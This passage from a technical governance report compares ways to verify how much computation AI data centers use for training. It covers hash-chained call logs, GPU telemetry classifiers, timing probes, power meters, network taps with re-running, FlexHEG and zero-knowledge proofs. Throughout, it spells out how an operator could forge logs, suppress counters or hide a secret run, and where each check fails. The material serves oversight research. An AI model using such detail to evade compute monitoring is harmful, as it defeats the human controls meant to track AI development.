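Changing or deleting a log entry changes every later hash in the chain. An operator with the whole log could recompute those hashes, so the verifier has to receive the latest hash at regular intervals. If it received one every minute, the operator could not rewrite anything older than a minute without producing a mismatch.

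The verifier can store hashes of the log instead of a full copy, while the operator keeps the entries and hands over any part the verifier asks for. At the 55 gigabytes per second estimated earlier for 100,000 accelerators, a full copy would grow by about 4,750 terabytes a day. One 32-byte hash per accelerator per minute would add 4.6 gigabytes a day. Ansari describes a similar proposal by Shavit, in which the accelerator's firmware periodically hashes the model's weights and sends the result to a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later analyze logs from a sample of chips.

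Storing hashes with the verifier prevents the operator from changing the log later, but not from recording false entries in the first place. An operator could prepare a simulated log in advance, sign its entries on schedule and send the matching hashes.

It could also stop sending them and blame a fault. Gu and colleagues point out that confidential computing does not protect availability, so whoever controls the host can shut down a guest at will, including one that holds the interceptor. Faults are common in honest training too, and Meta's job stopped 466 times in 54 days. A cautious verifier would assume that the chips ran at full speed during every gap. For 100,000 H100s, gaps totaling 1 percent of a 90-day period would leave room for

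$$1{,}000 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

This is more than the European threshold, so a log that is 99 percent complete could still be inadequate for a large data center. The verifier could reduce the uncertainty by asking for separate evidence that the chips were off during the gaps.

### Unpredictable tests

A simulator can produce a log without doing the arithmetic, so the verifier might ask for results that require it. The verifier could send each accelerator a random number at an unpredictable time. The accelerator would use the number to generate two matrices, multiply them and return a hash of the product within a deadline. The operator could not calculate the hash in advance because it would not know the number.

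The multiplication from the Llama example takes an H100 at least 14.5 milliseconds. One such test per minute would use about 0.02 percent of each chip's time, plus the time lost to interrupting the training job. The verifier would need an accelerator of its own to check some of the answers. It would also have to test all the chips at once, or the operator could answer every test from a few spare machines.

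Passing the test would show that working chips were present at that moment, but it would provide almost no evidence of what they did during the other 99.98 percent of the minute, when they could be training a secret model. Ansari discusses timed challenges for a more modest purpose, estimating a chip's location from how quickly it answers trusted servers, and considers this achievable in the near term.

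The verifier could also rent accelerators under an ordinary customer's name, run jobs with known operation counts and look for those jobs in the record. If the operator omitted one job in 20 at random, 60 test jobs would have about a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one omission. This would be a good test of careless logging, but it would not catch an operator that logged every customer's job correctly and left out only a run of its own. The method also does not work in a data center with no outside customers.

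### What a regulator could accept and a rival state could not

A domestic regulator could reasonably accept a record from a cloud provider that used measured boot, sent hashes to the regulator every minute and allowed inspections at short notice. The remaining ways to cheat would require the provider to commit fraud to protect a customer, probably with the help of several employees. The regulator could punish that fraud and question the people involved. It should be more cautious when the provider is also the developer, but it would have the same legal powers.

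Under a treaty, the operator might be a government or a company that follows its orders. The defenses would work in the same way technically, but they depend on conditions that a rival state could not enforce:

| The record depends on | Domestic regulator | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Honest signatures from the chip maker | Can investigate a maker under its jurisdiction | May suspect that the maker's government can obtain false ones |
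| A full list of machines | Can demand one and punish omissions | Has to find undeclared sites by other means |
| Inspections at short notice | Can rely on national law | Can enter only where and when the treaty allows |
| Employees who report fraud | Can protect them from retaliation | Cannot protect them if the host state treats reporting as spying |

Ansari's ratings show the same difference. Cloud providers' usage data and billing records are a strong fit for domestic regulation but are of limited use for a multilateral treaty. Physical inspection is feasible now and would be central to a treaty, but it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Ansari also cites a framework for auditing AI whose highest level combines short-notice inspections, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception. According to the framework, that level is not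 yet feasible.

A state could use specialized laboratories to alter individual chips, though Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of them. The greater danger is a hidden weakness added during design or manufacturing, because it would affect every chip in a production run. Measured boot, signatures and hypervisor inspections could then all give the expected results even though the record was false. A rival state would therefore have to treat the call record as a detailed declaration and test it against evidence that the operator does not control.

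## Checking the record against independent measurements

A measurement can test a call record only if the party that might falsify the record cannot falsify the measurement too. Readings that a cloud provider collects from its own machines may be good evidence against a tenant, but they add little if the provider is the suspect. Each measurement also exposes some errors and misses others:

| Error in the call record | Measurement that could expose it | Sign of the error |
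|---|---|---|
| Missing work on a declared chip | Built-in GPU readings, power | The chip is busy while the record shows it idle |
| Work on undeclared machines at a known site | Facility power | The site uses more electricity than the declared machines need |
| Training recorded as inference | Built-in GPU readings, re-running samples | Power and memory use follow the pattern of training, or the declared job does not reproduce the results |
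| Entries for work that never ran | Network taps, re-running samples | No traffic or results match the entries |
| One run recorded as several unrelated jobs | Network taps between servers | The jobs exchange data |
| Custom kernels with understated operation counts | Counters on the chip | The chip's total is higher than the record's |

None of them would reveal a data center that the verifier does not know about.

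### Built-in GPU readings

Nvidia's management library, NVML, reports readings such as a GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use without access to the customer's code or data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether nine of these readings, taken once a second, are enough to tell training from other work. They made 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. (The categories in their table add up to 149 workloads.) Their classifier combines the votes of 400 decision trees, using 166 statistics such as how regularly the power draw rises and falls over 30 seconds.

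The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, with a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent. On the hardest disguised workloads, its accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms in a large data center. Suppose that 3,250 of 100,000 chips are secretly training a model, enough to reach the European threshold in 90 days, and the rest are doing other work. The classifier would wrongly flag about 3,000 of the other chips, so nearly half of its alarms would be false. Monitoring for longer would help if the errors were random, but not if some legitimate workloads consistently resemble training.

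The classifier can contradict a record that lists inference on a chip that is really training, although it does not count operations. Simpler measures would often miss the discrepancy. Rahman and Tajdari calculated operations per byte of memory traffic for 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 fell within the range for training. The pattern over time was more informative.

Training across several GPUs was easier to detect, at 99.6 percent or more. Scher and Thiergart had doubted that communication within a server would be a useful sign of training, because inference also divides work among a server's chips. The newer result is some evidence against this, although none of the nine readings directly measures the NVLink traffic between GPUs. The experiments used at most eight GPUs and no custom CUDA kernels, so they do not show how well the method works on a frontier developer's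 clusters and software.

All of these results assume that the operator cannot alter or fabricate the readings. To ensure this, Rahman and Tajdari call for a protected path for reading the counters, signatures from a key in the hardware, and verified startup of the monitoring software. Current GPUs do not provide this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that anyone with privileged control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters.

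A cloud provider that wants to monitor a tenant needs access to the readings, but not protection against itself. NVML gets the readings through Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the tenant's guest under ordinary passthrough. A device proxy would give the provider access by moving the driver to the provider's side.

Reading more detailed counters can slow a job far more. WAVE, a 2026 system that identifies kinds of inference, uses 24 performance counters for each kernel and is 87 to 93 percent accurate. According to Rahman and Tajdari, its profiler would make a job take 13 to 54 times as long. They are comparing WAVE with their own method, but they give a plausible reason for the slowdown, which is that Nvidia built the profiler for debugging kernels, not for continuous use. A verifier could still profile a few steps at random. If each profiled step took 54 times as long, profiling one step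 in 10,000 would lengthen a run by about 0.5 percent.

### Probes for machines that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues consider the case where both the host and the GPU may be under hostile control. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle containing a fresh random number, checks the answer and measures how long it took, without reading any counters. If the GPU is also doing other work, the answer should arrive later.

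They use four kinds of puzzle, each of which tests a different part of the GPU:

- A search for an input whose hash falls below a target value keeps many processing units and much of the memory busy.
- A chain of calculations that the GPU has to do in order tests whether it can work without interruption.
- Matrix multiplications test the tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI.
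- Hashing a large block of data tests whether the data is in the GPU's own memory or somewhere slower.

The verifier averages the response times over many rounds and compares the average with a threshold. If the call record lists a chip as idle, an average above the threshold would be a reason to suspect missing entries.

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs" and do not claim that the method resists every attacker. Each probe gives evidence only about the moments when it runs, and it takes time away from the customer's job. The researchers acknowledge that the hash search uses a lot of power and produces a lot of heat, and they suggest matrix multiplication as a more efficient alternative. The method's main attraction is that it needs neither new hardware nor trustworthy counters.

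### Power at the wall

An operator who can forge a GPU's power reading may find it harder to forge readings from a meter on the building's supply, particularly if the verifier installed the meter. Petrie and Aarne describe power use as difficult to falsify without physical modifications.

Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop computer's GPU power readings with those of a power meter at the wall. Over 3,698 seconds of ordinary work, each additional watt in the GPU's reading corresponded to an additional 0.97 watts at the wall, with a typical error of 38 watts. The meter also detected activity that the GPU's readings missed. Some disguised workloads kept the host processor busy, which raised the power used outside the GPU from 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts.

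A secret run is harder to find in the power use of a whole data center. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other server parts. The 3,250 chips in the earlier example would account for at most 2.3 megawatts, or about 3 percent. A verifier whose estimate of the expected power was off by 5 percent could miss them. A better meter would not help much unless the verifier could also predict the power use of the declared work more precisely. The 32,500 chips that could reach California's threshold in the same time would be much easier to notice.

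The accuracy of the GPUs' own sensors is also uncertain. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Nvidia states that power readings are accurate to within 5 percent on two old generations, Fermi and Kepler, but gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on the A100's chip.

Converting energy into operations adds further uncertainty, because the number of operations per joule depends on the number format and on how much data the chip moves. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. A verifier who knew only the power draw could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two.

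Power measurements are better suited to testing whether accelerators were idle. If the call record shows that half of a building's accelerators did nothing for a month, but the building used nearly full power throughout, the mismatch would be very hard to explain. The test still works when the accelerators use encryption, because confidential mode leaves energy use about the same.

### Network taps and re-running samples

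A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues consider taps between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory, very difficult to install. Taps on the cables between servers would be easier to install but would miss everything that happens inside a server.

Taps on a data center's external connections are easier still. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would capture all traffic entering and leaving a data center. The device would make it harder to take a secretly trained model out of the building, though it would not directly prevent the training. The paper also suggests tapping the internal network to capture data from the computation itself.

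The most developed plan for using taps between rival states comes from MIRI. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft, proposes a system that neither side's chips could compromise alone. It would work as follows:

1. Taps compute hashes of all traffic in and out of a group of servers. Glass splitters in the optical fiber send the same hashes to the operator and the verifier.
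2. The operator keeps the original data and recomputes the hashes, to confirm that the taps have not sent the verifier anything else.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must put the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside the data center, along with a description of the work.
4. These computers belong to the operator, the verifier and a third party. They run the same computation again and compare the outcomes. The verifier receives only a short verdict, and only if all the computers agree.

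Re-running the declared computation would expose an invented log entry because the output would not match the recorded data. This check depends on repeating the arithmetic exactly, which is difficult on GPUs. They round after each floating-point addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cankaya argues that the computers doing the re-run can reproduce the original order if the GPU model, weights, software versions, division of work among chips and batch size are known.

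The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data center. If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the entries are false. With 3,000 checks, that limit falls to 0.1 percent. In the earlier example of gaps in the log for 100,000 H100s, 1 percent of the capacity was enough to cross the European threshold, but 0.1 percent would not be. In that case 300 checks would be too few and 3,000 would be enough, assuming that every entry covers the same amount of computing capacity and that a check always recognizes a false entry.

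Random checks can test only recorded work. To look for hidden work, Cankaya suggests filling a machine's unused memory with random data and requesting pieces of it at unpredictable times. Reading local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. A machine that returns the data quickly enough has little memory left for a secret model. But nobody appears to have shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

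Taps are harder to use for training than for inference. An inference system can fit within a few hundred accelerators, with mostly text crossing the boundary around them. A training run may fill a whole cluster, so the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the very fast links inside it, perhaps recording only random samples of the traffic.

Nobody has built the system, but Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and to take weeks or months to deploy. It would also need guards, inspections and sensors to detect hidden radio or acoustic signals, because data that bypassed the taps would leave no hashes.

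### Why a total may be too coarse for rival states

Cankaya does not expect a total of training operations, or the ratio of training to inference, to be enough for an agreement between rival states. The draft suggests that such states might, for example, have to report each model and get it approved before using it, keep its written reasoning understandable to humans, and ban some uses, such as secret influence campaigns.

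A count of operations provides little evidence of compliance with any of these rules. An approved model could use the same number of operations to write propaganda or to summarize legal documents. Cankaya therefore asks for evidence that identifies every forward pass and connects it to its input and output text.

This is a good argument if the agreement regulates how states use their models. It is weaker if the main rule is a limit on training compute, as in MIRI's own proposed treaty, because a correct total would then test the rule directly. But even that treaty would need evidence that the total was complete. Cankaya's draft leaves the question open, asking readers whether capturing every forward pass is too ambitious.

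A full call record would not satisfy this requirement either, because it contains the dimensions of the matrices and not the text.

More detailed evidence also creates more chances for false accusations. Cankaya notes that a mismatched hash could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The states would need to agree in advance on how to investigate, or a cheater could blame every mismatch on a malfunction. The same would apply to any mismatch between a call record and a power meter reading.

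### Counting operations in hardware

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposal to attach a small auditable processor to each accelerator and protect both with a tamper-evident enclosure. In the version that Petrie and Aarne develop furthest, the processor sits in the network card, where it can inspect all data passing between servers. Its software design would be public, so rival parties could check it for hidden functions.

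To keep the running tally of operations mentioned earlier, each device starts with an empty log and a new identifier, and records the work of its own accelerator. When it sends data, it attaches its log. The receiving device adds the counts for any accelerators missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for any that appear in both. Keeping a separate count for each accelerator avoids counting work twice. For example, suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the devices added their totals, the first would arrive at 5,000 instead of 3,000.

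This method links operations to the data they helped produce, which neither a chip's counter nor a power meter can do. It still needs an accurate count from each accelerator, so it has the same weaknesses as the source of that count.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside project to develop a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. If the parts were easy to fit to existing machines, deployment might take two to four years. If chip makers had to build the parts into new accelerators, it would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years for those accelerators to replace the old ones in frontier development. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would consider adding 1 to 2 percent to the cost of a data center a significant burden, or 5 percent if regulations required the equipment.

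New circuits could also check individual kernels. *ShadowScope* (2025) includes a design that adds monitoring units throughout the GPU to compare each kernel's behavior with a stored reference. The units do this during the computation, so they slow the chip very little. This check might show that a custom kernel had done more work than its declared version, but only on future GPUs whose maker agreed to include the circuits.

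### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could in principle use one to show that a training run followed a declared procedure and stayed below a compute limit, while keeping the model's design, weights and data secret.

Existing proof systems are far too slow to prove a training run. The fastest one for language models takes about 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Another takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would add about 500,000 times the computation of the training. These systems also replace floating-point numbers with a different kind of arithmetic, so they do not prove exactly what the GPU did.

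*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, argues that sampling can avoid most of this overhead. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the training procedure, the data and the initial weights. During training, the GPUs publish hashes of six intermediate results per layer at every step, and taps record hashes of the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks a step and some entries in its results. The developer reruns that part and proves that the entries match both the hashes and the declared procedure. If 1 percent of the entries were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would almost certainly expose at least one.

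The proofs can also include a running total of operations:

$$F_t = F_{t-1} + F_{\text{step}}, \qquad F_t \le F_{\max}$$

Here $F_t$ is the total after step $t$, $F_{\text{step}}$ is the number of operations in one step of the declared procedure, and $F_{\max}$ is the limit the developer promised to respect. The developer could not produce a valid proof for a step that took the total over the limit. However, the total covers only the declared run, so the verifier would still have to account for the rest of the hardware.

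Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, mostly from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. The estimate does not fit Meta's run well, because it assumes that each chip performs whole multiplications, while Meta split each multiplication among eight chips. The paper reports that current methods of fixing the order lose 64 to 89 percent of the communication bandwidth in such layouts, and proposes new software to avoid this loss.

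Despite its title, the proposal is best regarded as a research plan. The researchers think a deployable first version is possible in about 36 months, but they list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving a backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters. Earlier systems have done this for larger models, but only with the substitute arithmetic, so the open problem is presumably to do it for the GPU's own floating-point calculations. The proposal also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centers, all of which matter to frontier developers.

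### How interception compares

The table below compares the methods as of October 2026. "Against the operator" means against an operator who owns the machines and wants to hide a run.

| Method | Detail | What it reveals | Cost | New hardware | Against a tenant | Against the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call interception | Each call and its arguments | Much of the model's design | A few percent in tests on up to 32 GPUs, plus storage | None | Strong if the proxy is the only route to the chip | Weak alone |
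| Built-in readings | Likely type of work | Little about the model | No measurable slowdown | Needed to protect the readings from the operator | Good in tests on up to 8 GPUs | Weak on current GPUs |
| Timing and memory probes | Whether a chip seems busy | Little about the model | Chip time and power | None | Indications only | Indications only |
| Facility power | Energy over time | Little about the model | Probably low | Meters | Strong but coarse | Fairly strong with the verifier's own meter, but coarse |
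| Taps with re-running | Individual computations | Hashes and verdicts | Target below 10 percent of hardware cost | Taps and audit computers | Strong by design, untested | Strong by design, untested |
| FlexHEG counting | Operations behind each output | Can be limited to a total | $10 million to $100 million to develop | Processors and enclosures | Strong by design, not built | Strong by design, not built |
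| Zero-knowledge proofs | Declared steps and limits | Only the agreed claims | Estimated 2 to 10 percent of training cost | Network taps or verified network cards | Strong for declared runs, not built | Strong for declared runs, not built |

Call interception gives a relatively detailed record, and a provider could install it without waiting for a new chip. But it protects privacy relatively poorly and is more vulnerable to tampering by the operator, so it suits a cloud provider monitoring its customers better than two states monitoring each other.

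A call record's clearest advantage is that it lists the work requested inside each server. Taps between servers miss matrix multiplications that stay on one GPU and data that moves over NVLink, and a power meter cannot distinguish multiplications with different dimensions. A verifier who notices unexplained power use can check the call record for the kernels that ran at that time and investigate those without a known operation count.

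A call record could also make re-running easier. Cankaya notes that the batch size is the only fact needed to repeat a computation exactly that changes during inference. Many library calls include the batch size in their matrix dimensions, so an interceptor already records it. The verifier could check the operator's description of a sampled job against the recorded calls before re-running the job.

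The combination might be most useful for testing a claim that chips were only running a finished model. By the usual rule, each token of inference with Llama 3.1 405B takes about $8.1 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP. If the call record showed that 1,000 H100s had spent a day on this at 40 percent utilization, they should have processed

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 86{,}400 \times 0.4 \times 989 \times 10^{12}}{8.1 \times 10^{11}} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{10} \text{ tokens}$$

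A tap on the outside connection should then have captured roughly that much text. If it captured only a tenth as much, the operator would have to explain the other 38 billion tokens. The explanation could be innocent, such as synthetic data that never left the building, but the operator would have to produce that data for inspection. California's and Europe's rules might also require the developer to count the compute used to generate it.
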